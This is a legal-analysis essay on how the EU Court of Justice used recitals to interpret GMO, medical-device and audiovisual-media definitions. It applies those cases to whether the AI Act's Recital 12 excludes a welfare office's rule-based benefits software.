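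Gene editing had appeared or mostly developed after 2001, and nobody had yet established its risks with certainty. Following the Conseil d'État, the Court said that these risks "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenesis, for two reasons. Direct changes to a plant's genes can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and the new techniques produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers than random mutagenesis. The Court also cited four other recitals, on irreversible effects, the control of risks, the precautionary principle and the need to follow the development of GMOs closely, and two articles that name the precautionary principle. It concluded that exempting all mutagenesis "without any distinctions" would compromise the protection that the directive was meant to give.

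The Court held that the exemption covers only organisms from mutagenesis techniques that meet two conditions, conventional use in a number of applications and a long safety record. It took this test almost word for word from Recital 17. The question on validity would have arisen only if the exemption had covered all mutagenesis, so the Court did not need to answer it.

The Court also held that Member States may regulate the exempt organisms, as long as they respect EU law, in particular the free movement of goods. A plant excluded from the directive therefore cannot necessarily be released freely. If this reasoning carries over to the AI Act, the welfare office could win its argument on Recital 12 and still be subject to national rules on automated decisions.

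### The Advocate General's reading

Six months earlier, Advocate General Michal Bobek had proposed the opposite result. He accepted that mutagenesis can produce GMOs, but he thought the exemption covered every mutagenesis technique, old or new, that met the annex's own condition. The applicants relied heavily on Recital 17 to argue that the legislator had meant to exempt only safe techniques. Bobek, who would later mock the practice of choosing whichever recital one likes, found no support for this in the directive's text, history or internal logic.

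Advocate General Bobek also refused to limit the word "mutagenesis" to its meaning in 2001. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *EU's Highest Court Issues Advisory Opinion Supporting Exemption of Directed Mutagenesis Products*, reported his view that courts should interpret the directive dynamically, and that the Court would be rewriting the legislator's text if it added further limits to the exemption. He thought the legislator should keep the law reasonably up to date with the science. In his view it had done so by amending the GMO rules several times, according to the lawyer Geert Glas in European Seed's *So, What Did The Advocate General Bobek Say Exactly?* (2018). Glas had reached much the same conclusions in his own legal article on the case, and the seed industry had asked him for his view of the Opinion.

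Bobek's reading was less permissive than it sounds, because he too thought that Member States could regulate what the directive left out, as the headline of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), made clear. He compared the legislator to an architect. The architect may design a room called "mutagenesis" and decide to keep it empty, which would mean that the EU had judged these techniques safe and that no Member State could add rules. Or the architect may leave that space outside the house, which would mean that the EU had made no statement about safety. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier argue that the Court followed neither plan, because it found a judgment about safety in Recital 17 but still let Member States add rules.

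### The recital against the annex

The annex exempts mutagenesis, and the judges called gene editing "directed mutagenesis" throughout. Yet they held that the gene-edited organisms were not exempt, because of a condition that appears only in the preamble. This gave them reason to discuss the rule that nobody can use a recital to depart from a provision, or to read it in a way clearly contrary to its wording, but they did not mention it.

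The Court connects these steps by finding the annex inconclusive because it refers to mutagenesis in general. This link is weak because a general word normally covers everything of its kind. A tax exemption for "bicycles" would not become unclear when someone invents a new type of bicycle. The drafters also knew how to limit the exemption in the annex, since they did so with the condition about recombinant molecules.

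The recital can be read in two ways. The Court read it as a test that each technique has to pass. The recital may instead give the legislator's reason for listing mutagenesis in Annex I B, which was that mutagenesis had a long safety record in 2001. On this second reading, the recital explains the annex, as recitals are meant to, and the annex applies as written. The Court did not explain why it chose the first reading, which treats a recital as a source of legal conditions. Baratta had said that the Court does not do this in principle.

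Beck, then a doctoral candidate in Freiburg, defended the result better than the judges did. He distinguished the generic meaning of mutagenesis, any method that induces mutations, from its meaning in the directive. If the legal term followed scientific usage, he argued, scientists could change the scope of a law by changing their vocabulary, without a decision by any elected body. On this view, recital 17 is evidence of what the legislator meant by the word in 2001. This brings the judgment close to the rule, since the recital is used only to interpret a term. But the argument works only if the word is open to a narrower meaning, and nothing in the annex suggests one.

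The 2005 cheese case is an awkward comparison because the Court there followed the general categories in the operative text, even though a recital suggested that only some of the products belonged in the scheme. The gene editing case differed in three ways. Recital 17 expressly refers to the directive's scope, whereas the cheese recital only described how officials calculated a payment. A strict reading of the exemption supported the same result as the recital. The precautionary principle supported both, just as equal treatment had supported the air passengers' case. The Court also avoided having to decide whether the annex was valid, as a literal reading would have required.

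At first sight, this case helps the welfare office, because the Court let a recital determine what a law covers and copied its words into a binding answer. But the refused applicant can point out that the recital narrowed an exemption that an article had already created, while no article of the AI Act exempts rule-based software. She could also ask the judge to treat Recital 12 as an exemption and read it strictly, so that any doubt about whether staff "solely" defined the program's rules would count against the office. The office's best reply is that Recital 12 explains a definition, which determines what the law covers in the first place, and that strict reading applies only to exceptions from a rule that already covers the case. The Court itself read the exemption strictly but did not read the definition of a GMO that way.

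### Outcry and defence

Some scientists called the ruling "catastrophic" or "absurd". Stefan Jansson, a plant biologist at Umeå University in Sweden, had grown a CRISPR cabbage in his garden and eaten it in 2016. After the judgment he photographed a plant he had also photographed the day before. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature*, and wondered whether he had to remove it. Two days after the ruling, the chemical companies Bayer and BASF announced that they would pursue plant gene editing outside the EU. The Commission's group of chief scientific advisors called for a revision of the directive.

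Most of this criticism concerned the outcome, and lawyers were less critical of the reasoning. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier thought the conclusions on gene editing were neither groundless nor surprising, because earlier legal studies had predicted most of them and the Court seldom relies on a law's drafting history in the way Bobek did. They added that, from a scientific point of view, the judgment is as objectionable as the directive it interprets. Testbiotech (2018), a German group critical of genetic engineering, had stressed in a legal dossier answering Bobek that an organism's status under the directive depends on the process used to alter it, not on the organism that results. On that view, two identical plants can have a different legal status, which puzzled Jansson.

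The passage on risk has fewer defenders. Beck found the legal reasoning legitimate but called the claims about risk unsubstantiated. He wrote that most scientists dispute that gene editing is as risky as transgenesis, and that producing new varieties quickly is not a danger in itself. He also thought the judges had not needed the passage. Under Recital 17 the question is whether a technique has a long record, and a method from 2012 could not have one in 2018, however safe it was. The procedure is partly to blame, since in a preliminary ruling the Court works largely from the facts that the national court sends, and the Conseil d'État had already described the risks in these terms. Bocken (2021), in *The legal status of genome editing*, still listed the accuracy of the Court's scientific data among the disputed points, along with its reading of the definition and of the legislator's intention.

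### Back to Luxembourg: cells in a dish

The judgment did not settle how to treat the in vitro method, which had produced the herbicide-resistant varieties in the catalogue. In 2020 the Conseil d'État ruled against the French government, relying heavily on the 2018 judgment. The government took no steps to comply, and the nine organisations returned to court to ask for a penalty payment, as FeedNavigator's *Top EU court removes plant gene modification technique* (2023) recounts. The Conseil d'État then referred the matter to the Court of Justice again. Breeders use the same chemicals and radiation on cells in a dish as on whole plants, but growing cells in a dish can itself cause genetic changes. The French judges asked whether those changes affected the method's exemption.

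Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court to leave the method outside the directive, according to Agence Europe's *Random in vitro mutagenesis must be excluded from GMO legislation* (2022). The Court broadly agreed on 7 February 2023, in Case C-688/21. According to its press release, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a technique with a long safety record on whole plants is also exempt when used in vitro.

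The judges refused to exempt every technique that changes DNA by the same process as an old one, because a new feature might produce mutations of a different kind or at a different rate, and experience with the old technique would then prove nothing about the new one. But they also refused to drop the exemption whenever breeders modify an old technique, since this would make it "largely redundant". Even a strict reading must therefore leave an exemption something to cover. A modified technique loses the exemption only if someone establishes that its new features are likely to cause mutations that differ in nature or rate from those of the old one.

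To decide whether work on cells in a dish was enough to bring an organism under the directive, the Court turned to the annexes. The legislator had listed in vitro fertilisation among the techniques that do not produce GMOs and had exempted a form of plant cell fusion carried out on isolated cells, so it evidently did not think such work was enough. The judges thus used the operative provisions to determine how far the test from Recital 17 extends, which is a more orthodox method than the one they had used in 2018. The burden also looks different, because in 2018 uncertainty about risk was enough to keep gene editing under the directive, whereas in 2023 a difference had to be "established" before a variant of an old technique lost its exemption.

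Spranger (2023), in *Ad hoc expert opinion on the judgment of the European Court*, written for Germany's nature conservation agency, found the judgment convincing. He warned that press reports were wrong to say all random mutagenesis in vitro was now exempt, because a method with no established counterpart on whole plants still falls under the directive. More boldly, he thought that even a revision of the directive was unlikely to exceed the limits the Court had set, because the Court had tied its reading to the precautionary principle, which is in the treaties.

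### The legislator's answer

The revision came anyway. In 2019 the Council asked the Commission for a study in light of the 2018 judgment. The study, published in 2021, concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made with certain new techniques. It also found that laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited mutation from a natural one, so inspectors cannot enforce the difference. Spranger criticised this argument, accusing some in the field of neglecting detection methods so that they could later claim the law could not work.

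The Commission made its proposal in July 2023, and Parliament approved the Council's version on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules as the Court interpreted them.

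The new law covers plants produced by directed mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the target. It sorts them into two categories. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that Parliament approved, gives the reasons for the split. Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. They are exempt from the GMO rules once an authority has confirmed their status. The criteria for this category include limits on the size of some changes and on the number of changes per plant. All other plants produced by these techniques fall into category 2 and remain GMOs.

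The legislator thus abandoned the test that the Court had taken from Recital 17. Category 1 depends on the change in the plant's DNA, not on the age of the technique. This is close to one part of Bobek's Opinion, in which an organism would not be a GMO at all if its modification could have occurred naturally. But the legislator also addressed some of the farmers' union's concerns. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, whatever the size of the change, because growing it can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, two of the risks that the applicants had raised in 2015.

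The Court's 2018 reading of "mutagenesis" in Annex I B will still apply to animals, fungi and microorganisms after the reform. The new regulation excludes them because the legislator considered knowledge about them more limited, and Regnault-Roger and colleagues list the lack of a route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among its gaps. Spranger's claim about constitutional limits also remains open, since the Court has yet to rule on whether the exemption for category 1 respects the precautionary principle.

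### Techniques that arrive after the law

In *Confédération paysanne*, the Court read the directive's definition of a GMO as open to new techniques but its exemption as closed to them. A technique from 2012 could therefore fall under the 2001 directive without benefiting from the exemption. Advocate General Bobek would have interpreted both the definition and the exemption in light of scientific developments.

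The choice between the two readings decides who has to wait for the legislator. Under Bobek's reading, new techniques would have entered the market without the directive's risk assessment, and people who feared them would have had to campaign for a change in the law or for national rules. Under the Court's reading, breeders had to campaign instead. It took them nearly eight years to get a new regulation, which will apply ten years after the judgment. A court that expects such delays has some reason to choose the reading under which a mistake does less lasting harm, and the directive's recitals describe the effects of releasing living organisms as possibly irreversible. The drawback is that harmless plants are delayed as long as dangerous ones.

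It is also unclear whether the exemption can expand over time. The Court's reasoning excluded techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive's adoption, which suggests a fixed date. But its formal answer contains no date and requires only conventional use and a long safety record, both of which gene editing could one day have. Garnett asked whether "conventional" means ten years, twenty years or five months, and neither judgment contains a figure.

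How far this approach reaches beyond GMOs depends on the reason for the exclusion. Recital 17 exempts old techniques because people have experience with them, which nobody can have with a technique that does not yet exist. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes software because human beings alone defined its rules. A new kind of program would therefore not fall outside that exclusion simply by being new, though one written by an AI model might, because human beings alone would not have defined its rules. The open reading of the definition transfers more easily. The drafters of the GMO directive used "inter alia" to leave room for later techniques, and the AI Act's drafters asked in Recital 12 for a definition flexible enough to accommodate new technology.

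## Medical devices and software: a recital that narrowed a definition

The recital in the gene editing case limited an exemption already in an annex. The AI Act contains no exemption for ordinary software, so the welfare office has to use Recital 12 to narrow a definition. The Court of Justice did something similar in 2012, when it relied partly on a recital about software to add a condition that the definition of "medical device" did not state. The Court returned to the definition in 2017, in a case about prescription software, and in July 2026, in a case about hospital wristbands.

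### A brain recorder for researchers

BioSemi, a Dutch company, made ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Hospitals record the same signals to examine patients, but BioSemi sold ActiveTwo to researchers, mainly in the cognitive sciences, who tested healthy volunteers. The law firm Covington quotes BioSemi's promotional material, which described the product as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease". ActiveTwo therefore had no CE marking as a medical device. With this marking, a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Brain Products, a competitor that sold a similar system with the marking for clinical use, sued BioSemi in Hamburg.

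Under Directive 93/42, the law then in force, a medical device was any article that its manufacturer intended for use on human beings for one of four purposes. The first two concerned disease and injury, and the fourth was contraception. Brain Products relied on the third, "investigation, replacement or modification of the anatomy or of a physiological process". A machine that records brain waves seems to fit those words, and the appeal court in Hamburg agreed that ActiveTwo had every feature the text required. But it ruled for BioSemi because it inferred from the provision's aim and history an unwritten condition that the product must also serve a medical purpose.

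Brain Products appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in *Messgerät* (2011). The German judges doubted that the unwritten condition existed. They thought the name "medical device" did not establish it, because a defined term gets its content from the definition. They added that only the first two purposes were necessarily medical. Breast implants can be purely cosmetic and a diaphragm need not prevent any disease, yet the directive covered both. They concluded that the wording did not support the condition and that the structure of the definition clearly weighed against it.

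The fifth recital of the 1993 directive also supported their view. It called for a high level of protection for patients, users and others, and the judges did not think a manufacturer should be able to remove that protection by disclaiming any medical use.

Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi disagreed with them. According to the law firm William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*, he argued that the directive's certification procedure could not work for research equipment. A device passes only if its benefits to the patient outweigh its risks. A healthy volunteer is not a patient and gains nothing from the experiment, so every research product would fail. Each buyer also combined ActiveTwo's components differently, so there was no standard product to assess. To prevent abuse, he proposed that a product that by its nature serves only medical purposes should count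 as a medical device whatever its manufacturer calls it.

The Court of Justice ruled in *Brain Products* on 22 November 2012 that an article for investigating a physiological process is a medical device "only if it is intended for a medical purpose" (Charles Russell Speechlys, *Court Of Justice Clarifies Meaning Of Medical Device*, 2013). So ActiveTwo did not need the marking. The judges did not adopt Mengozzi's safeguard, although the trade magazine Building Better Healthcare printed it as part of the ruling in *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* (2012).

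### What the software recital contributed

The recital was one of several arguments from context. The Court noted that the directive's title refers to "medical" devices, that its articles refer throughout to patients, and that the Commission's guidance defined devices as articles intended for a medical purpose. It also considered Directive 2007/47, which had amended the definition to include stand-alone software. Recital 6 of that directive says that software is a medical device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for one or more of "the medical purposes set out in the definition", but that "software for general purposes when used in a healthcare setting" is not. The Court concluded that the legislator had made it "unequivocally clear" that use in a medical context is not enough to make software a medical device, and that the manufacturer must intend it for a specifically medical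 purpose.

ActiveTwo was a measuring apparatus, so the recital, which concerns software, did not apply to it directly. It is still reasonable to extend the recital to apparatus, because the definition lists software and apparatus side by side with the same four purposes, and it would be odd to require a medical purpose of one and not the other.

However, the recital is weaker evidence than the word "unequivocally" suggests, and it could hardly have decided the case alone. The phrase "the medical purposes set out in the definition" seems to imply that all four listed purposes are medical. Brain Products could have used the same words to argue that investigating a physiological process is a medical purpose by definition. The recital's second sentence does not fit the facts either, because it concerns general software used in a hospital, whereas ActiveTwo was specialised equipment used outside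 one.

The directive's aims mattered at least as much. The 1993 directive was meant to replace differing national rules with common ones so that devices could circulate freely. Compulsory certification restricts that circulation, and only the protection of public health can justify the restriction. On a literal reading, sports equipment that measures how an organ functions would also have needed certification, without any health reason for it. Maria Isabel Manley of the law firm Bristows, quoted in Hospital Pharmacy Europe, thought that such a reading would have covered toothbrushes and false nails.

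The German judges had foreseen this objection. They suggested that a pulse watch used only to improve training does not "investigate" a physiological process in the directive's sense, and that a bathroom scale merely measures weight. Courts could then have avoided absurd results by reading the third purpose sensibly, without adding a condition. The Court of Justice preferred one general condition, which is easier for a manufacturer to apply but depends more on how the manufacturer describes its product. Purposive interpretation narrowed the law here, although critics associate it with the expansion of EU law.

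*Brain Products* is a better precedent for the welfare office than the gene editing judgment because the Court was interpreting a definition, not an exemption. The definition's words appeared to cover the product, but the Court used the context, including a recital, to exclude it. This did not contradict the text, which did not specify whether an investigation had to be medical. The office would still need other arguments alongside Recital 12, because the recital in *Brain Products* was supported by a title, a body of guidance and the law's aims.

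When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Messgerät II* (2013) and set a limit that the Court of Justice had not. It held that a manufacturer can keep a product with both medical and other possible uses outside the law's scope if it excludes medical use clearly and does not act arbitrarily. An exclusion is arbitrary if, for instance, it is scientifically untenable or contradictory. BioSemi passed this test because its customers were scientists who would understand the restriction, and because ActiveTwo could not diagnose anything by itself. A buyer would first have had to install a conversion program and then add diagnostic software from another company.

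### Prescription software and its modules

In *Brain Products*, a competitor wanted the directive to cover another company's product. Five years later, manufacturers wanted it to cover their own products, because it forbids Member States to obstruct the sale of devices that bear the CE marking. In November 2014 the French government had made certification compulsory for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. These programs had to meet requirements on security, good prescribing practice and cost. The cost requirements included showing prices and allowing prescriptions under generic names. Snitem, the trade association of the medical technology industry, and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État to annul the rules. Philips sold a program of this kind for intensive care and anaesthesia, which Bister identifies in a French commentary as IntelliSpace Critical Care and Anesthesia. Snitem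 and Philips argued that at least some prescription software was already a medical device and that France could not demand a second certificate.

The Conseil d'État asked whether a program that uses a patient's data to warn the doctor about overdoses, contraindications or drug interactions is a medical device, even though it has no direct effect on the patient's body. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as *Snitem*, the Court of Justice held that software must meet two cumulative conditions to be a medical device, one on the objective pursued and one on the action that results from it.

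On the first condition, the Court repeated what it had said about Recital 6 in 2012, that a specifically medical purpose is necessary and use in a medical setting is not sufficient. A program meets this condition if it compares a patient's data with the drugs the doctor is considering and automatically analyses the dangers. The Court said that programs that only archive, collect and transmit data do not meet it. Neither does a program that merely tells the doctor the name of the generic equivalent, or one that displays the contraindications from the drug manufacturer's instructions.

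The last program is not a medical device, although a doctor consults those instructions to treat patients safely, which one could easily call a medical purpose. The two programs differ because the first works out something new about a particular patient, while the second shows everyone the same text. The Commission's guidelines on medical software, which the Court cited in support, drew a similar line. Software that creates or modifies medical information about an individual patient, for instance by calculation or comparison, can be a device, but software that only stores or archives information, compresses it without loss or runs simple searches cannot. So although the Court presented the first condition as a question about the manufacturer's purpose, its examples depended largely on the program's function.

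The second condition proved easy to meet. The definition excludes products that achieve their main effect on the body by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, which separates devices from medicines. The Court held that these words do not require a device to act directly in or on the body. To support this broad reading, it relied on Recital 6, which had helped to narrow the definition on another point. It took the recital to show that the legislator had focused on the purpose of the software and not on how its effect on the body comes about. Most software affects a patient only through what a doctor does with its output, so a requirement of direct action would have defeated much of the 2007 amendment.

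The Court answered that software with at least one function of the kind described is a medical device "in respect of that function". If a program combines modules that meet the definition with others that do not, only the modules that meet it fall under the directive and need the CE marking, unless the others are accessories to a device. The manufacturer has to identify which modules are devices and, under the guidelines the Court cited, the boundaries between modules. Suppose a hospital program has an interaction checker, a patient archive and a billing screen. France could not require an additional certificate for the checker once it bore the marking, but the directive did not stop France from requiring one for the archive or the billing screen.

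Regulators could apply this quite mechanically. France's medicines agency published a chart, ANSM (2019), that takes a developer through a series of questions: whether the software uses patient-specific data, whether a function does more with the data than store, transmit or search it, whether the result benefits an individual patient, and whether its purpose is medical. The manufacturer's intention matters mainly in the last step.

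### Blank wristbands

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation, has since replaced the directive. Its Article 2(1) requires the manufacturer to intend the product for one of the listed medical purposes, so the condition that the Court read into the old definition in *Brain Products* is now part of the operative text. Annex XVI deals separately with some products that have no medical purpose. A lawyer for the refused applicant could point out that the legislator knew how to move such a limit from a preamble to an article, but did not do so for rule-based software when it adopted the AI Act in 2024.

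The first important judgment on the new wording concerned plastic patient wristbands. In June 2023 Diagramm Halbach, a German distributor, sold bands made by Zebra Technologies to a nursing service. The bands were blank, and the buyer could print names, numbers or barcodes on them. Zebra advertised such wristbands as helping staff check the "five rights" of medication (the right patient, drug, dose, time and route) and quoted statistics on medical errors. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German association that takes legal action against unfair competition, sued because Diagramm Halbach had not checked whether the bands had a CE marking and a declaration of conformity, which distributors must do only for medical devices. The Regional Court of Bochum leaned towards the view that the bands were not devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but it referred the case to the Court of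 Justice in May 2024.

The Court of Justice gave judgment in *Diagramm Halbach* on 2 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that, under the judgment, a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose and it is objectively capable of performing one of the medical functions in the definition.

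The first test depends on the manufacturer's own statements on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. Zebra's document qualified, but only statements about the product's use are decisive. The document described that use as identifying patients, while the five rights and the error statistics were background that helped sales. On the second test, the Court found that a blank band cannot by itself diagnose, treat or monitor anything. A nameplate, a badge or an identity card would identify the patient just as well. The lack of a clinical evaluation was consistent with this conclusion, though the Court said that a missing evaluation does not by itself keep a product out of the regulation.

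The Wettbewerbszentrale argued that a wristband, like the prescription program in *Snitem*, supports safe medication. The judges rejected the comparison because the blank bands processed no patient data and generated no information for a clinician. They also repeated that software confined to archiving, collecting or transmitting data is not a medical device.

The second test prevents a manufacturer from turning an ordinary product into a medical device by describing it as one. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the Bochum court had noticed that some makers of similar wristbands seemed to have added the marking purely for marketing. The judgment gives less guidance on the opposite case, where a product could clearly serve a medical function but its manufacturer denies that it has a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke's lawyers write that deleting medical language will not take a product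 outside the regulation if it falls within the definition. Yet if both tests are necessary, a product without any stated medical purpose seems to fail the first one. The blank wristbands failed both, so the Court did not have to resolve this. The German limit of 2013, that a disclaimer must be clear and not arbitrary, remains the most useful guide from these cases.

Lawyers immediately saw the relevance for AI in healthcare. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device?* predicts that the reasoning will interest software companies much more than makers of wristbands. Sidley makes a similar point about borderline software and AI-enabled tools.

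### Purpose and mechanism

The AI Act is structured much like medical device law. It regulates products that companies place on the market, requires a CE marking for high-risk systems and defines "intended purpose" in Article 3(12) by what the provider, the Act's counterpart to the manufacturer, specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Whether a system is high-risk often depends on that purpose. A system intended to assess whether people qualify for public benefits can be high-risk, while the same technique in a video game usually is not. The Court will probably look at the medical device cases when it interprets "intended purpose" in the AI Act. A court could then ignore a benefits tool provider's general slogans, focus on what the provider says about actual use, and be suspicious of a disclaimer that makes no sense for the product. Intended purpose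 is harder to determine for AI agents, which can take on many tasks that their provider never listed.

The parallel fails one step earlier, on whether the product is an AI system at all. Article 3(1) requires a system to produce its outputs by inference from its input, but does not require any particular use. The definition mentions a system's "explicit or implicit objectives", but any objective qualifies. BioSemi could keep ActiveTwo outside the directive by stating clearly that it was not intended for medical use. The welfare office cannot take its program out of Article 3(1) by stating that the program is not AI, and the refused applicant cannot bring it in by showing how much the decisions matter.

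A program can therefore fall under either law without the other:

| Program | Medical device? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a patient's drugs against a table of interactions that pharmacists wrote by hand | Yes, under *Snitem* | No, if the limit in Recital 12 holds |
| Detects interactions with a model trained on patient records | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts hospital parking demand with a trained model | No | Yes |
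| Archives patient files without analysing them | No | No |

The first row shows why *Snitem* is an awkward authority for either side in the welfare case. Medical device law treats a simple, hand-written program as a serious matter because an error in it may harm a patient. The refused applicant would like the same approach applied to her allowance. But the Court relied on a definition based on intended purpose, and the office can reply that the AI Act's legislator chose a different criterion.

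The Court's use of context does carry over. The office could copy the argument from the title, since the old directive concerned "medical" devices and the AI Act concerns "artificial intelligence", a phrase few people would use for a program that compares an income with a fixed limit. The applicant could answer with the German judges' point that a defined term gets its content from its definition. That point failed in 2012, though against more opposing arguments. The argument from the law's aims is harder for the office to copy. In *Brain Products* nobody could name a health reason for certifying sports equipment, whereas the applicant can name a reason for regulating a program that wrongly refuses housing money.

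Both sides would also dispute whether a court can split the program. Suppose the office adds a trained model that selects some applications for a fraud check, while the hand-written rules still decide the rest. Under *Snitem*'s approach, only the fraud module would fall under the AI Act. That approach worked for medical software because one program can have several functions, each with its own purpose. But inference is a feature of how a system works, and Article 3(1) defines a system. If the model's fraud score becomes an input to the hand-written rules, the refusal depends partly on inference, and the office would struggle to say where the AI system ends. If the two modules share only a screen, the case for separating them is much stronger.

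## Newspaper videos, Gmail and Skype: older definitions meet new services

Two years before the Court of Justice split medical software into modules in *Snitem*, it had to decide whether to split a newspaper's website. The site had a page of short videos, and a recital in the EU's directive on television and video services placed electronic newspapers outside the directive's scope. In 2019 the Court had to decide whether Gmail and a paid Skype function were telecommunications services under a 2002 definition. The legislator has since rewritten both definitions, adopting the Court's reading for newspaper videos and extending telecommunications law to services that the old definition did not cover.

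### Three hundred clips in the Tyrol

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010 sets common rules for television and on-demand video, for example on advertising and the protection of minors. Article 1 originally defined an audiovisual media service as one whose "principal purpose" was to provide programmes that inform, entertain or educate the general public. A programme had to be comparable to television in form and content.

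The legislator dealt with newspapers only in the preamble, not in the article. Under Recital 28, the directive's scope "should not cover electronic versions of newspapers and magazines". Under Recital 22, the definition should exclude services in which video is "merely incidental", such as a website with animated graphics or short advertising spots. Both recitals limit the scope, but Recital 22 explains the article's phrase "principal purpose", whereas Recital 28 excludes a type of publication without linking it to any words in the definition. The media lawyer Irini Katsirea (2017), in *Newspaper Websites as Audiovisual Media Services*, called Recital 28 "somewhat limply worded". Commentators had disagreed since its adoption about whether it excluded every video on a newspaper's site.

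New Media Online ran the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian regional daily. A link marked "Video" led to a separate page with more than 300 clips, lasting from 30 seconds to several minutes. They included local news, street interviews, sport, film trailers, craft ideas for children and videos sent in by readers. In October 2012 the Austrian regulator, KommAustria, classified this page, but not the newspaper's site as a whole, as an on-demand audiovisual media service. The company therefore had to report the service to the regulator and comply with the other rules of Austria's law on audiovisual media services.

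New Media Online objected that the videos were a minor part of its site and that short clips were nothing like television. It lost its first appeal and went to Austria's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Austrian judges leaned towards assessing the video page separately, reasoning that a provider could otherwise escape the directive by adding other services to its website.

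### The Advocate General's portal

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar took the newspaper's side. Ó Fathaigh (2015) reports in *Advocate General considers newspaper website containing video not covered by AVMS Directive* that Szpunar conceded a literal reading of the definition might support the regulator, so he relied on the directive's aims and the legislator's intent. He argued that the legislator had included on-demand services to prevent unfair competition between similar businesses, so the directive should reach only services that compete directly with television, such as those offering films and series. He also objected that the regulator's reading would cover a great many websites whose main activity was not video, and that national authorities would struggle to supervise them. It would also make coverage depend on a site's architecture, because only videos collected in a catalogue would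 count.

He read Recital 28 in an updated form because, according to the Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-347/14* (2015), he thought its language was outdated. Newspaper sites had become portals that mix text, pictures and video, and he regarded such a portal as "the current form" of what the legislator had called an electronic version of a newspaper. On this view, the recital was evidence that the legislator wanted multimedia portals in general, not only those of the press, to stay outside the directive. Online video might still need rules, for instance to protect minors, but the legislator would have to write them.

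Szpunar was willing to let an exclusion widen as technology developed, as Advocate General Bobek was three years later with the exemption for mutagenesis. But Recital 24 calls for "programme" to be interpreted dynamically in light of developments in television, which points towards wider coverage. Katsirea made this objection and called Szpunar's understanding of television parochial. Szpunar did not share the fear that video companies would pass themselves off as news portals, because he expected regulators to recognise a real video service easily.

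### What the Court left of Recital 28

The Court of Justice disagreed with him on 21 October 2015 in *New Media Online*. Its President, Koen Lenaerts, was the Judge-Rapporteur. The judges found that the clips were programmes, because the definition set no minimum length and television also shows short items. A regional broadcaster, Tirol TV, had produced some of the clips and carried them on its own website, so the clips competed with regional television news.

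The judges held that the exclusion in Recital 28 does not remove a video service from the directive merely because the website's operator publishes an online newspaper. They shared the Austrian court's concern about evasion, and noted that companies diversify and merge, so classifying a service by its company's main business would often give the wrong result. The Court also cited Recital 10's aim of a level playing field and reasoned that consumer protection could not depend on whether a company offers video as a sideline or as its whole business. It therefore asked what the principal purpose of the video service was "in itself and regardless of the framework in which it is offered".

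The Austrian court had to decide whether the video page had content and form independent of the newspaper's written articles, or was only an "indissociable complement" to them. The Court of Justice noted that very few articles linked to the clips and that visitors could watch most of them without reading any article, which suggested that the page was independent. It did not treat the separate web address as decisive, because otherwise publishers could avoid the rules by redesigning their sites.

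After this judgment, Recital 28 has hardly any effect of its own. A newspaper site whose clips illustrate its articles is outside the directive, but it would be outside even without the recital because of its principal purpose. A video section that meets the definition is covered despite the recital. The judges did not cite the rule from the Swedish cattle case, but the result is consistent with it, since the recital could not exclude a service that the article covered. The Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-347/14* (2015), nevertheless presented the exclusion of electronic newspapers as something the directive "expressly provides".

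Although the judges wanted to look at substance, publishers can still influence the outcome by how they design their pages. The News Media Association's *AVMSD and Online Regulation Briefing* (2022), which reproduces the judgment for British publishers, suggests that embedding videos in articles and adding many close links could help keep them outside the rules. Katsirea expected newspapers to do this. She still preferred the Court's approach to that of the British regulator Ofcom, which had emphasised the website as a whole in an appeal by the *Sun*.

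If the welfare office ever adds a trained model to its program, this precedent would make it hard to claim that Recital 12 protects the model because most of the surrounding software consists of hand-written rules. Whether the recital protects the rules themselves depends largely on whether it resembles Recital 22 or Recital 28 of the media directive. If it explains the word "infers", as Recital 22 explains "principal purpose", the Court can use it to interpret the definition. If it simply lists a kind of software as excluded, the Court may apply it only to software that already fails the test in the article.

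### Peugeot asks to be regulated

In the next case, the company wanted the definition to cover its service. In February 2014 Peugeot Deutschland posted a 15-second video, "Peugeot RCZ R Experience: Boxer", on its YouTube channel. German law required advertisements for new cars to state official fuel consumption and CO2 emissions, and the video did not. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental organisation, sued in Cologne and won at first instance and on appeal. But the German rules exempted audiovisual media services, so Peugeot argued before the Federal Court of Justice that its channel was one.

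The Court of Justice rejected this in *Peugeot Deutschland* (2018), without an Opinion from an Advocate General. It interpreted the definition using Recital 22, where the legislator had written that the term was meant for mass media in their role of informing, entertaining and educating people. The judges reasoned that the principal purpose of a promotional channel is to sell, and that although an advertisement may inform or amuse its viewers, it does so only as a means of selling.

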